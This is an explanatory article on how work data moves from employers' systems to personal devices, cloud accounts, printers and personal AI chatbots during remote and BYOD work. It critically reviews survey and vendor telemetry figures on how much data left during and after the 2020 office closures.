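# Remote work, personal devices and the movement of work data to personal storage

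## What does it mean for work data to move to personal storage?

Work data moves to personal storage when a file, or part of one, ends up somewhere the employer does not administer, such as a private laptop or phone, a home printer's memory, a USB drive, a sheet of paper, or a personal email or cloud account. People who work from home or on their own machines make such copies, often to get a job done. Government security agencies have published advice on using personal devices for work since at least 2013. The issue grew much larger in 2020, when pandemic lockdowns sent millions of people home to work at short notice.

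In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an analyst is at home in the evening with a report due at nine the next morning. Her work laptop connects to her employer's network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that is so slow tonight that a large spreadsheet will not open. Webmail works without the VPN, so she signs in on her own laptop, downloads the spreadsheet from a colleague's message and moves it to the desktop. A cloud service uploads everything on that desktop to her personal account, because she agreed to this when she set up the laptop. She prints two pages of tables to check by hand and pastes an awkward paragraph into the AI chatbot she uses at home to make it clearer. She then sends the finished report to her work address from her private email, because that account is already open.

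The report arrives on time. Some or all of the data also remains on the private laptop, in the cloud account, on paper, in the chatbot's history and in the sent mail folder. If someone asked her the next day where the data was, she would probably remember only the laptop and the paper.

What she did is a workaround: a way of getting work done that departs from a security rule because the approved way is slow, missing or blocked. Nurse, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Remote Working Pre- and Post-COVID-19*, describe much the same chain of events. Employers rolled out technology in a hurry, it worked badly, and staff could then turn to services such as Dropbox or Google Drive for confidential files. (They compiled a list of risks from industry, press and academic writing. They did not count how often anyone did this.)

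### Remote, hybrid and BYOD work

Telework, or remote work, means working somewhere other than the employer's premises. *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from *remote access*, the ability to reach the organisation's non-public computers from outside. NIST (2020) repeated both definitions in March of that year, as offices were closing. Most teleworkers use remote access, but someone who edits a saved file on a train is teleworking without it, and can do so only because a copy is already on the laptop.

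Bring your own device (BYOD) is an arrangement in which staff use their own phone or computer for work, with or without conditions from the employer. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* on personal phones and tablets defines BYOD more narrowly, covering only devices whose access to data the organisation knows about and actively manages. It classes devices and services the organisation does not know about as "shadow IT". The analyst's laptop is BYOD in the broad sense but shadow IT in the British one, so a figure for "BYOD" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

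An employer can enforce settings, see activity and erase data on a managed device, but not on an unmanaged one. Who owns a device doesn't fully determine whether it is managed, because a personal phone can hold an app or "container" that the employer controls, alongside the owner's photographs and messages. A file in the container is still in storage that the employer administers. If the file ends up in the phone's own folders, it has moved to personal storage without leaving the phone.

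In the United States, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote over the year to August 2026, 26% were hybrid and 62% worked on site, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). These shares are based on 39,121 responses to a monthly online survey in which people report where they worked on each full day of the previous week. "Hybrid" means working some days on the premises and some at home within that week, so a person who works from home every other Friday counts as hybrid one week and on site the next. The remote and hybrid shares were slightly higher in early 2024, at 13% and 29%, according to figures from the same survey project quoted in *Work From Home and Privacy Challenges* (Alashwali, Peca and colleagues, 2025).

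The official count is lower. The headline figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026) is a share of everyone at work, including part-timers and teenagers, and counts any paid hours at home as telework. Across 2025, the Bureau estimated that 10.5% of workers did all their hours at home and 11.9% did some. The two sources nearly agree on the fully remote share, so most of the gap is in the hybrid group. Barrero and colleagues exclude part-timers from their shares and acknowledge that their respondents may be unusually comfortable with technology. Either could raise their hybrid figure.

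Remote work is also concentrated in jobs that consist largely of handling files. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026) reports a telework rate of 55.8% in professional and technical services and 47.2% in the information industry, compared with 7.7% in leisure and hospitality. None of these figures separates employers' laptops from private ones, so they show only the size of the population in which copying could happen.

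### Reaching data, keeping it and sending it on

An employee can access work data from a personal device, keep a copy on that device, or send a copy to a personal account, but studies often don't distinguish between the three. For example, a shop manager who checks the rota on her phone and a consultant who stores a client's accounts on his home computer would both answer yes to a survey question like "Do you use your own device for work?"

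Reaching data means that the device displays it. With a remote desktop, programs and files stay on the employer's computers and only a picture of the screen is sent to the user. Microsoft's *Control access from unmanaged devices* describes a similar arrangement in the browser, where people on unmanaged devices can open documents but cannot download, print or sync them. An employer can end this kind of access by closing the account, which leaves the person with only what they remember or have photographed off the screen.

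Saving or sending work data differs from only viewing it because it creates another copy, and closing a work account doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. A spreadsheet that an analyst has downloaded to her own device still opens after her work password stops working. If she saves it to her personal cloud account, it is also available on any device where she signs in, and is held by a provider whose contract is with her. Security specialists call any movement of data out of an employer's systems *egress*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2013) makes a similar distinction, advising that employees' own devices may be suitable for accessing non-sensitive data, while accessing and potentially storing sensitive data calls for devices from a list.

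In practice, though, accessing work data is hard to separate from storing it, because ordinary software stores some of what it displays. Souppaya and Scarfone sort remote access into four designs. In a tunnel, such as a VPN, the programs and data are on the user's machine. In a portal, they stay on a server that sends out web pages or screen images, and whatever reaches the device normally stays there much more briefly. The other two designs are remote desktop access and direct access to an application over the internet, such as webmail. All four can let users copy files to their devices. Even when a user only views data, all four can also leave copies that nobody asked for in a browser's cache (pages it stores so that they load faster next time) or in a page file (disk space where the operating system temporarily stores the contents of memory).

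### The routes

The most obvious way work data moves to personal storage is when a user chooses to save or download it to a private computer. Software also tends to make further copies automatically. A word processor may write recovery files, a backup program may copy the whole disk overnight, and a mail program may create a temporary file when someone opens an attachment without saving it.

Printing at home is also deliberate. Besides the paper copy, the printer holds the document in memory while it prints, and some models store it for longer. Scanning turns paper into a file, and the user chooses where to save it unless the scanning app uploads to a cloud account by default.

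A USB drive holds only what somebody puts on it, so moving work data to one is clearly a choice. The drive has no network connection, so nobody can erase it remotely, and ordinary deletion often leaves the contents recoverable.

Emailing a file to oneself puts copies in the sender's sent folder, in the personal inbox, and on every phone or laptop that fetches mail from either account. One advantage for the employer is that a message from a work address usually leaves a record in the employer's mail system, while plugging a USB drive into a home computer does not.

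Cloud folders copy files without the user choosing to copy each one. They do this through sync, which is automatic copying that keeps the same files, settings or passwords on several devices or in a cloud account. The user agrees to sync once, perhaps by clicking through a set-up screen, and the software then copies every file that lands in the folder. When the analyst decided to put a spreadsheet on her desktop that evening, she made no decision about copying it to the cloud.

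Browser profiles can also move work passwords to personal devices. If someone signs in to a browser on a work machine with a personal account and lets it save a work password, sync copies that password to every other device on the account, which may include a tablet the family shares. Protection on those devices varies. Kotak, Habler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Security Threats and Working from Home Culture* that Firefox lets users protect saved logins with a primary password but stores them in readable form by default. This can start on a fully managed computer, without any work file leaving it.

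A person who pastes text into a personal AI account deliberately selects and pastes it, but may not feel they are making a copy, because they are asking a question. Yet the service typically stores the conversation in the account's history, and the provider may also use the text for training, depending on its terms and the user's settings. Barrero and colleagues found that hybrid workers use generative AI more than fully remote or fully on-site workers do, but their comparison does not separate employers' accounts from private ones.

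### What the employer loses

When a spreadsheet is on an employer's server, a log can record who opened it and when. The employer has no such record for a copy on an analyst's laptop, so if someone steals the laptop, nobody at the company can establish whether anyone read the file. The UK Government requires departments that let staff use personal phones for work to log activity inside the managed container as fully as they would on a government phone. This requirement doesn't cover activity outside the container, so the government also requires controls against copying, backing up or syncing data out of it.

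The employer also loses the power to take the data back. According to the New Zealand NCSC's *Bring Your Own Devices*, whether an organisation can wipe a lost device depends on its technical ability, its legal ability and the user's agreement. An employer may well have none of these for a home computer or a private cloud account. Some limits on the employer's control are deliberate. British departments must be able to cut off a personal phone's access and, where technically possible, erase the work container, but they may not enrol the phone in their standard full management system, because that would expose the owner's private data and risk wiping it by accident.

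The analyst's laptop may have encryption and current security updates, and may even be better maintained than the one her employer issued, but the employer cannot verify this. Organisations can make staff promise to secure their devices, but, as Souppaya and Scarfone observe, they generally cannot enforce such agreements automatically. Office machines get their updates and password rules from a central system, while home computers are "unsupervised", in the words of Kotak and colleagues. Family and friends may use them too, a risk that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *End user device security for Bring-Your-Own-Device (BYOD) deployment models* lists among the causes of accidental leaks. The UK Government's *BYOD guidance device security considerations* attributes the added risk mainly to attackers getting more opportunities. With sensible precautions, a break-in on an unmanaged device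 does about as much damage as the same break-in on a managed one.

The worst loss is probably the knowledge that the copy exists, because without it nobody tries to repair the other losses. The UK Government's *BYOD Guidance* recommends regular audits of the business data on personal devices, and removal of that data when someone leaves or replaces a device. This is good advice for copies that an audit can find or that the employee remembers. But suppose the analyst erases her laptop before selling it two years later. The spreadsheet is still in her cloud account and will appear on her new laptop when she signs in.

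At companies that develop AI, the most sensitive files include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so closing an employee's account does not prevent the use of a copy that has already left the company's systems.

Well-meant copying like the analyst's can look identical to theft while it is happening. Nurse and colleagues list both staff who turn to a private cloud service because the approved one is failing and staff who use the lack of oversight at home to steal. *Mobile technology*, an advice page for businesses in Northern Ireland, recommends that employers stop staff from moving work data into personal storage "inadvertently or deliberately", and the same technical block works for both. A log entry for a spreadsheet downloaded at nine in the evening would be the same if the analyst had been planning to take it to a competitor.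 Often only later events distinguish the cases, such as whether she deletes the file, forgets it or takes it to her next job. Even then the distinction can be unclear, because someone who copied a file to meet a deadline may find a different use for it after she resigns.

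## What do studies of bring-your-own-device programs show?

Many people used their own phones and laptops for work before their employers had decided whether to allow it. SCL's *Survey Shows Prevalence of Data Storage on Personal Devices and Lost Data* (2012), a news item about research commissioned by the data recovery company Kroll Ontrack, reports an estimate that 10.3 million British employees did or stored work on personal devices. The following year, only 23% of 2,000 American office workers surveyed knew of a bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policy where they worked, according to MobileVillage. With BYOD, staff don't have to carry two phones, as NIST points out, and employers don't have to buy the second one. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using smartphones and devices as an adult social care provider* (2026) says that, for English care companies, personal devices cost less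 and are already familiar to staff, but are less secure and give the employer less oversight.

### Where a downloaded file ends up

Suppose the analyst with the nine o'clock deadline works for four firms in turn, each with a different form of BYOD, and downloads the same spreadsheet to her own device at each one.

The first firm sets no conditions. The spreadsheet goes into her downloads folder, next to her own files, and quite possibly into one of the automatic cloud backups that UK Government guidance describes. When she resigns, the firm can ask her to delete the file, but it cannot erase either copy. She may also have given a repairer her password by then. The *BYOD Guidance Executive Summary* raises this possibility. It was published by CESG, the agency that advised the British government on computer security at the time.

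The second firm makes her enrol the whole device in its mobile device management (MDM) software. *BYOD Security* (Downer and Bhattacharya, 2022) describes how a program on the phone takes instructions from a server on the company's network, and how the two identify each other by exchanging certificates. ACCA's *We brought our devices, now what?* explains that MDM covers everything on the device, not only the apps that handle company data. The firm can therefore require a passcode and, if she loses the phone, erase everything on it, including the spreadsheet and her family photographs. But the erase command works only on that phone, and only once it is online. If the spreadsheet was already in her personal cloud backup, that copy survives and may reappear when she restores the backup to a new phone.

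The third firm manages only its own apps, which together form a container on the phone. This approach is called mobile application management (MAM), and ACCA's example is an Outlook app for work email with its own PIN. A spreadsheet she downloads inside the container stays there, provided the firm has blocked copying and backup to the rest of the phone, as British government departments must. The firm can later erase the container without deleting her photographs. But it can't stop her from photographing the screen with another phone, and she can still email the spreadsheet from the work app to her private address unless the firm's mail system prevents it.

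At the fourth firm she installs nothing and opens the spreadsheet in her own browser. The firm can't erase anything from her device, so what stays there depends on its server settings. If the servers block downloads, at most some cached pages remain. If they allow downloads, the spreadsheet is saved to the same folder as at the firm with no conditions, and this firm can't reach it either. CESG's *BYOD Guidance Architectural Approaches* also warns that a malicious website can attack a firm's internal web pages through an ordinary phone browser that has access to both.

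### What the surveys counted

Downer and Bhattacharya surveyed Australian workers about the rules they worked under and how they behaved. The anonymous online survey was open for three months, and participants who used mobile devices in their jobs were recruited through social media and professional contacts. The target was 250 participants, but the reported percentages suggest that about 35 people answered the first questions and about 27 answered the last ones. Nearly all the percentages in the first part of the results are multiples of 1/35, and many later ones are multiples of 1/29 or 1/27, so the paper's "3.7%" would represent one person.

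Nine of about 29 respondents said their employer trusted staff to keep work data on their devices without supervision. Three said their employer allowed it under strict monitoring, three said it allowed only public data, and six said it banned storage altogether. Another two said staff had no permission but sometimes stored data anyway to finish tasks after hours. Downer and Bhattacharya conclude that about 59% of employees store work data on their devices. That figure combines all of these answers except the ban, so most of the people it includes said only that their employer allowed storage and may not have stored any data themselves.

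In their introduction, Downer and Bhattacharya also cite three earlier publications in which employees admitted exploiting loopholes when they disagreed with a BYOD policy or had trouble with a security method. Their own respondents reported more compliance. Twenty of 27 said they followed every policy, three sometimes ignored rules they found a nuisance, and one admitted not complying with some policies. People probably understate their own rule-breaking, even anonymously. About 36% of those who answered a question on drawbacks, perhaps five people, avoided some data altogether because of the security around it. They made no stray copies of that data, but they may also have left work undone.

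Jack, Singh and Mars (2013), in *Pitfalls in computer housekeeping by doctors and nurses in KwaZulu-Natal*, studied people who were not in any BYOD scheme. They gave a questionnaire to 193 doctors recruited at professional training meetings and 207 nurses from hospitals and occupational health clinics. This was a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for the whole province. Of the 360 who used computers, 297 used one at home, and 94 of those were its only user. Only 30 of the 360 knew that the data on the computers they used was encrypted, and 198 did not know whether it was. Seventy-two had emailed patient information, 30 of them with consent.

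Jack and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "No malicious intent", doubt that these doctors and nurses were wilfully breaking the rules. The large number of "don't know" answers shows that many people handling medical data could not say how well it was protected. This fits the authors' view, although the survey did not measure intent directly. The professional guidelines of the time allowed encrypted, password-protected patient records on CD-ROM but did not mention home computers. The results don't show how many patient files were on home computers, because the encryption figures combine computers at work and at home.

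Direct figures on personal storage come mostly from companies with something to sell. Huddle's *Research Reveals Enterprises Sitting on Security Time Bomb* (2013) is a press release from a firm whose product competes with Dropbox for office documents. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 2,000 British office workers for it in April 2013, using an online panel with quotas for age, sex and region. Of these workers, 43% kept work documents in personal cloud services, most often Dropbox (22%), followed by iCloud (14%) and Google Drive (13%). Men were more likely to do so than women (49% against 39%). IBTimes' *Employers Face 'Massive Security Issue' With Use of Personal Devices at Work* reports a wider gap by age, with 59% of those aged 18 to 24 doing so against 40% of those aged 39 to 65. Even if only 100 of the 2,000 were under 25, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size. But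 younger staff tend to hold different jobs from older ones, so age may not be the cause.

The 43% is the most useful number in Huddle's release because it refers specifically to storing documents in a personal cloud account. The headline figure of 91% covers anyone who used a personal device to "store, share, access or work on" documents, which would include a person who read one email on a phone. IBTimes reported this as more than 90% *storing* documents on personal devices. It also reported that 60% used "their own" external hard drives, but the release mentions only external hard drives, some of which may have belonged to employers. Later that year, *Research warns of blurred lines around device security and ownership* (Alsop, 2013) reported that 59% used personal devices to store and work on company content, another figure from Ipsos MORI's polling of British office workers for Huddle.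 The 32-point difference between this and the headline figure is probably due more to the wording than to what staff did.

A 2013 report from Symantec, which sold security software, found that 37% of employees moved their company's intellectual property into cloud storage without permission, according to Out-Law News. The report drew on a survey of more than 3,300 people in six countries by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Comparing the 37% with Huddle's 43% doesn't show that most storage in personal clouds was unauthorised, because the two surveys covered different countries and "intellectual property" is a narrower and more loaded term than "work documents". Someone who would readily admit to putting meeting notes in Dropbox might not describe them as company IP.

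### The dispute over managing private phones

Employers could reduce their uncertainty by putting mobile device management (MDM) software on every private device. Staff have reasons to resist this, because it could expose their personal data or lead to accidental erasure, and the British government barred full enrolment of private phones for the same reasons. When Downer and Bhattacharya asked whether BYOD security invaded people's privacy, four of 27 respondents answered yes, ten sometimes and 13 not at all. They suggest that people are uneasy partly because they don't know how far the monitoring goes or feel that their company doesn't trust them. Some respondents also worried about whether their devices could cope with the security software. Only two of the four who answered yes had MDM installed, which Downer and Bhattacharya treat as a sign that Australians trust their employers more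 than Europeans and Americans do, but two people are weak evidence for that comparison.

An employer can argue that it may be legally liable for a breach on a device it doesn't own. The UK Government lists that liability among the risks of BYOD, but it limits what a department may learn about a private phone outside the work container. The department may make only yes-or-no checks, such as whether the owner has set a passcode or whether someone has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. If it suspects that the phone was involved in a breach, it may inspect only the container, and only remotely. In exceptional cases it can ask the owner to hand over the phone, but the owner can refuse.

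This seems a fair compromise, and Downer and Bhattacharya found that employees generally accept monitoring if it affects only work apps. But the employer cannot see anything outside the container. The British government clearly expects some official business to end up there, since its policy refers departments to separate guidance for information requests about work that staff have done over WhatsApp or private email on the same phone.

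Employers can instead supply the device. UK Government departments must do this by default, and may allow BYOD only when a senior security officer has approved the specific use. Small firms may be moving in the same direction. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides official statistics from a random sample of 2,112 British businesses. Among those with one to nine employees, 64% allowed access only from company-owned devices, up from 58% a year earlier. These figures are based on firms' own reports of their rules, which some staff may well break.

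The Department of Health and Social Care's advice depends on the task. It says care workers could use their own phones for messages about travel conditions and changes of timing, and for rotas and leave requests if they have had thorough training. For core work such as care plans and updates on a person's condition, the department considers company devices better in most cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that no organisation can carry out all its functions securely on BYOD alone, however well it configures the system. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD* quotes the centre's advice to any employer that has given administrator rights to people on private devices: "revoke that access immediately, then come back."

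### Does permission increase copying, or reveal it?

An employer that starts a managed BYOD scheme will almost always find more work data on private devices than before, because it previously had no way to look. Suppose that 40 people in a firm of 100 keep work files on private laptops without the firm's knowledge. The firm then introduces a managed container for work files, which 60 people use, while 15 still keep files elsewhere. The firm's records now show 60 private devices with work files, up from none, although the number of people with copies in personal storage has fallen from 40 to 15. Because the records don't cover files outside the container, they would be the same if that number had risen to 55.

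To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask staff about files outside the container before and after the scheme began, and ideally compare them with colleagues who joined it later. The surveys by Huddle and by Downer and Bhattacharya were each done at a single point in time and made no such comparison. Comparing employers that allow BYOD with those that don't wouldn't settle the question either, since a firm may write a policy precisely because its staff already use their own laptops.

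The American survey shows that a good deal of copying happens without a policy that staff know about. Huddle's *US research warns of blurred lines around device security and ownership* (2013) reports that 52% used personal devices to store and work on company content, while only 23% knew of a BYOD policy. If both figures cover all 2,000 respondents, at least 29% of office workers used their own devices in this way without knowing of a policy, even if everyone who knew of one was among the 52%. That 29% is more than half of those who used their own devices for company content.

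Some employees who kept work data in personal storage may have had informal permission. According to Intermedia, a company that sells cloud services to businesses, many IT departments condoned keeping work data in personal cloud storage (Alsop, 2015, *Intermedia research reveals worrying personal cloud storage habits in the workplace*). For example, a manager might tell an employee to put a file in their personal Dropbox, and no policy document would record that permission.

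Some evidence also suggests that withholding an approved tool leads employees to put files in unapproved ones. Alsop (2013), in *72% of employees stuck with unauthorized file sharing services*, described a survey with more than 5,000 responses in which 72% of employees used unauthorised free services where they had no business-grade alternative. Workshare, which published the survey, had an interest in that conclusion. The figure also lacks a comparison with the share of employees who used free services despite having an approved one.

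The main argument that permitting personal devices increases copying is that it gives people more opportunities to work. Someone with work email on her own phone will open attachments in places and at hours when she would otherwise not have worked. About a quarter of Downer and Bhattacharya's respondents said that BYOD had directly led them to work overtime, and about half said that it sometimes had. More work on a private device presumably means more files on it, but the survey did not measure this.

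The likely effect therefore depends on the form of BYOD. Permission without conditions gives the employer no new records, and it probably leads to some additional copying because it removes a reason to hesitate. A container gives people an approved place for files they might otherwise have kept in their own folders, so it probably reduces copies in personal storage if they agree to install it. Containers were rare among Downer and Bhattacharya's respondents. Apparently two of about 30 reported that their employer used them, six reported remote wiping, and nine had employers that simply trusted them with the data.

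## How much work data moved when offices closed, and how much moves now?

The BYOD surveys depended on what staff remembered and were willing to admit. By the time offices closed in March 2020, some employers also had software on their computers that automatically recorded when files left the machine. Such records are usually called telemetry. Digital Guardian, which sells such software, used its telemetry to compare the weeks before and after the closures.

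Digital Guardian compared January and February 2020 with 1 March to 15 April, using anonymised data from nearly 200 customers around the world in industries including finance, manufacturing and health care. The volume of data that employees copied to USB devices rose by 123%. The volume leaving by all routes, including email and the cloud, was 80% higher in the month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. From that day to 15 April, employees uploaded 336 terabytes to the cloud, which the company described as a 72% increase on January and February combined.

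### From a percentage to a daily rate

Employees uploaded 336 TB from 11 March to 15 April, 72% more than in January and February. The percentage understates the change of pace because it compares 36 days with 60. Uploads averaged 9.3 TB a day in the later period, nearly three times the 3.3 TB a day in January and February, when the total was about 195 TB (336 TB divided by 1.72).

This calculation assumes "combined" refers to a comparison of two totals. If Digital Guardian had already adjusted for the different lengths of the periods, daily uploads rose by only 72%. The USB figure has the same ambiguity. If it compares the total for the 46 days from 1 March with the total for the previous 60 days, daily copying to USB nearly tripled.

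Nine terabytes a day is a modest amount when spread over 200 customers, at about 47 gigabytes each. For a hypothetical customer with 1,000 employees, that would have averaged 47 megabytes per person per day, roughly the size of one long slide deck. Totals also don't show who did the copying. An engineer who backs up a 2 TB project folder adds as much to the total as 40,000 colleagues who each upload a 50-megabyte file.

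The rise may also have been partly a one-off, because people who leave an office at short notice take what they think they will need. Suppose uploads ran at 19 TB a day for the first two weeks after 11 March and then fell back to 3.3 TB. The total for the 36 days would still be about 336 TB, the same as if the daily rate had nearly tripled and stayed there. Weekly figures would distinguish the two cases, but Digital Guardian's announcement doesn't include any.

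About 74% of the data on USB devices, and more than half of all the data that left, was classified under the customer's own rules. This suggests that much of it was ordinary company data rather than personal files. It doesn't show how sensitive the data was, because such labels can range from "internal" to "secret" and Digital Guardian gave no breakdown. The announcement's subtitle refers to hundreds of terabytes on USB drives in employees' homes, but the only volume in its list of findings is the 336 TB that went to the cloud.

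### What the terabytes include

Digital Guardian's cloud total does not separate personal accounts from employers' own cloud services. If a company told its staff in March 2020 to move shared files into its OneDrive so they could work from home, those files would count as egress and add to the 336 TB, even though they stayed in storage the employer administers. The USB figure is less ambiguous, but it could include encrypted drives that employers issued for moving work files.

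Digital Guardian also published one figure for everybody, without separating staff at home from staff on site. Many employees of its manufacturing and health care customers presumably kept going in. If copying had risen among staff at home and stayed flat among those on site, the closures would be the obvious explanation. The company gave no figures for the spring of 2019 either, so a seasonal rise could account for some of the increase, though hardly for a doubling.

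All of the customers had paid one vendor to monitor their data, so they were not typical employers. The software also records only what happens where an employer has installed it. If the analyst's employer had been a Digital Guardian customer, software on her work laptop would have missed both the spreadsheet on her own laptop and the copy in her cloud account. The figures therefore count some harmless movement and omit some harmful movement, and nobody can tell from the published numbers which error is larger.

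Even so, a 123% rise in copying to USB within a few weeks is hard to explain without the closures. Copying probably did increase, but the size of the increase for personal storage alone is unknown.

### The claim that staff became 85% more likely to leak files

In December 2020, Code42, which sells software for detecting leaks by insiders, announced that employees were 85% more likely to leak sensitive files than before the pandemic. Its note on method describes a survey of 623 IT security leaders and 586 business decision makers in the United States, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, the research firm that also did Symantec's 2013 survey. The note doesn't show how Code42 calculated the 85% figure, and it includes no telemetry or earlier survey for comparison. The sample did not include ordinary employees.

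The web page for Code42's *2021 Data Exposure Report* lists the 85% first among its key findings and also describes only the survey. In a promotional article on Threatpost, Code42 repeated the number and said it had "nearly a year of data to look at". That might mean the 85% came from the company's own monitoring software, but the article doesn't show how the figure was calculated either. To check the claim, a reader would need to know what counted as a leak, how many people Code42 observed and which two periods it compared, none of which is in the announcement.

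The number's meaning also changed as people repeated it. "85% more likely" is a relative change. If 10 in every 100 employees leaked a file before the pandemic, 18 or 19 would do so afterwards. In SC Media's *Employees 85% more likely to leak files today vs pre-COVID*, Code42's chief executive, Joe Payne, said that the vast majority of "that 85 percent" were malicious insiders, as though the figure were a share of people. A few days later, Sjouwerman (2020), in *85% Of Employees are More Likely to Leak Files Now Than Pre-Coronavirus*, wrote that 85% of employees had become more likely to leak, which is a different and much stronger claim.

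Payne also used "malicious" more broadly than the word suggests. He said he did not mean criminals, and his examples were a programmer who changes jobs and takes software he wrote, and someone who takes a customer list.

Security Magazine's *Business documents are the most exposed type of data* reports that Code42's telemetry recorded 144 million "file exposure events" on 185,000 machines in November 2020. That is about 26 events per machine per day, close to the 22 files per employee per day that Code42 reported. Few people deliberately send 22 files a day to places their employer doesn't trust, so sync programs probably moved many of them. A third of the exposed files were business documents and 5% were source code. Weekends accounted for an average of 17.8% of exposure in the last quarter of 2020, and their share reached a new high around Thanksgiving.

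Data from a single month can't show a change since before the pandemic. In July 2021 Code42 published a lower average of 13 exposure events a day, counting files that insiders moved to untrusted locations by email, messaging, cloud or removable media. Exposure may have fallen, or the second count may have used a narrower definition.

Senior staff, at least, were keeping copies of their work on personal devices before 2020. Winston & Strawn's *Study Finds Majority of CEOs Create Data Risks for Their Employers* (2018) reports that 93% of chief executives and 79% of business leaders acknowledged doing so in a Code42 survey of nearly 1,700 security, IT and business leaders in three countries. Since 79% of business leaders already kept such copies, that share could not have risen by 85%. In the following year's survey, 43% of business decision makers admitted using personal email to send company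 files and work with colleagues, according to Winston & Strawn's *Code42 report finds companies are not sufficiently combatting risk*. In February 2020, just before the lockdowns, Code42 warned about company files that sync to personal cloud accounts.

The 85% therefore adds nothing to Digital Guardian's evidence. It may be roughly right, but nobody outside Code42 has the means to tell.

### Using a personal device and saving on it

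Terabytes also don't measure how many people were copying. HP Wolf Security's *Blurred Lines and Blindspots* has the most detailed survey data on this. YouGov surveyed 8,443 people in seven countries for HP between 17 and 25 March 2021, a year into the pandemic. All of them had been office workers and were working from home at least as much as before, so the survey's percentages don't apply to employees in general.

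Of these workers, 69% had used a personal laptop, printer or scanner for work since the pandemic began. Thirty-seven percent used a private computer to reach work applications, 32% used one to reach the main company network, and 34% used a home printer to scan documents and share them with colleagues or customers. Only 5% used a private computer to save work documents.

For each person who reported saving work documents on a private computer, about seven reported opening work applications on one. Treating "69% use personal devices for work" as the share of people who hold copies of work documents could overstate that share by a factor of ten or more.

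But the 5% is probably too low. HP introduces the list of activities as things people had been doing "more often in the past year", and the press release, HP (2021), also uses "more often" for the 69%. If YouGov put the question that way, a consultant who had saved clients' accounts on his home computer since 2015, and kept doing so at the same rate, would not be counted in the 5%. The press release gives the 37%, 34% and 32% but omits the 5%, which is the lowest figure in the report's list and the most directly relevant to stored copies.

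People may also not count the copies that software makes for them as saved. The analyst who put her spreadsheet on her desktop might well have answered that she "accessed" it. With 8,443 respondents, chance would move a figure of 5% by only about half a percentage point, so the wording creates much more doubt than the sample size. The 5% is best treated as a minimum.

Home printers may have produced more copies than private computers did. A document that someone scans at home becomes a file on some device before it goes to a colleague, although that device may be a work laptop. Another 7% of respondents sent work documents to a home printer from a mobile phone. The 21% who used a home printer to save files to the company network over a VPN were putting them into storage the employer administers, but the printer could have kept an image too. (HP sells printers, and it launched a range of security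 products together with the report.)

IT managers seem to have underestimated how many workers used personal devices for work. In a separate survey for HP, 1,100 IT decision-makers estimated that an average of 53% of their workers did so, compared with 69% in the YouGov sample. The two groups came from different companies, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference between their workforces. Much of the data people worked with at home was the kind employers worry about. Customer data and operational data were the most common types, at 43% each, and 13% of respondents mentioned trade secrets, roadmaps or company plans.

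Trend Micro (2020), another security company, surveyed more than 13,000 remote workers in 27 countries and found that 39% used personal devices to reach company data, often through cloud services. This figure isn't directly comparable with HP's 37%, which covers only private computers. Trend Micro also counted phones and tablets, so reading one work email on a phone would presumably have been enough. Its announcement has no figure for how many people saved work data to their devices, but it reports that 36% of those surveyed had at least one personal device without basic password protection. For some of them, a housemate could have opened whatever was on the device.

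In a smaller questionnaire in April 2020, 264 people in 13 European countries described the equipment they were using to work from home. Personal machines made up 36% of the equipment, and company machines without management software another 16%.

The combined share was 37% in IT (about 26 of 71 people), 52% in electricity and energy, and 74% in education and research (about 42 of 57). The sample was not random. Invitations went to organisations taking part in EU-funded research projects, and contacts there passed them on to colleagues, so a few universities with the same habits could account for most of the 42. In a random sample of the same size, the margin of error for education and research would be around 11 percentage points either way, and the gap with IT would be too large to put down to chance. Respondents could also choose only one kind of equipment, even if they switched between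 a work laptop and the family computer.

### Uploads to personal cloud accounts now

More recent data from Netskope measures the share of users who upload data, rather than the volume uploaded. Netskope sells a service that inspects employees' web and cloud traffic. The service separates an employer's account with a provider such as Google Drive from an employee's own, which removes the main defect of Digital Guardian's cloud total. Between October 2024 and October 2025, 31% of users in the average customer organisation uploaded data to personal cloud apps each month. Netskope reports that this share grew by 21% over the year, which implies that it started at about 26%.

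Netskope's 31% covers uploads of any data, and people keep their own files on work computers, so some of the 31% were probably uploading personal files such as holiday photographs. In WatchGuard's *Employees Drive Rising Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), an announcement from another security vendor, 55% of 684 employees of small and medium-sized firms said they used work devices for personal activities.

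Counts of policy violations come closer to measuring work data. Many employers use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks the contents of an upload against rules and can warn the user or block the upload. About 63% of Netskope's customer organisations apply DLP to personal apps. Of the violations in those apps, 54% involved regulated data such as financial or health records, 22% intellectual property, 15% source code, and 8% passwords and keys. In Europe, the share involving regulated data was 63%, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*.

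These shares depend partly on what software can recognise. It is much easier to write a rule that detects payment card numbers, which have a fixed format, than one that detects an unpublished research idea. Intellectual property may therefore make up more than 22% of the data that actually leaves.

The share of people uploading grew even as the proportion of organisations with real-time controls on data going to personal apps rose from 70% to 77% over the year. Yet total traffic to cloud apps through personal accounts hardly changed, which is another reason not to convert Netskope's percentages into volumes, or Digital Guardian's volumes into numbers of people.

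### Personal AI accounts

The analyst also pasted a paragraph into the chatbot she uses at home, a route with no equivalent in the 2020 figures. Netskope found that, among people who use AI at work, the proportion with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over the year to October 2025, while the proportion with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The proportion using both rose from 4% to 9%.

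The number of people using personal AI accounts still went up, because the number of AI users tripled in the average organisation. Netskope puts current use at 15% of staff each month, so a firm of 1,000 people would have gone from about 50 AI users to 150. The number using personal accounts would have risen from 39 (78% of 50) to about 70 (47% of 150). This calculation is rough because it applies averages across many organisations to one imaginary firm, but the growth in users is large enough to outweigh the fall in the share with personal accounts.

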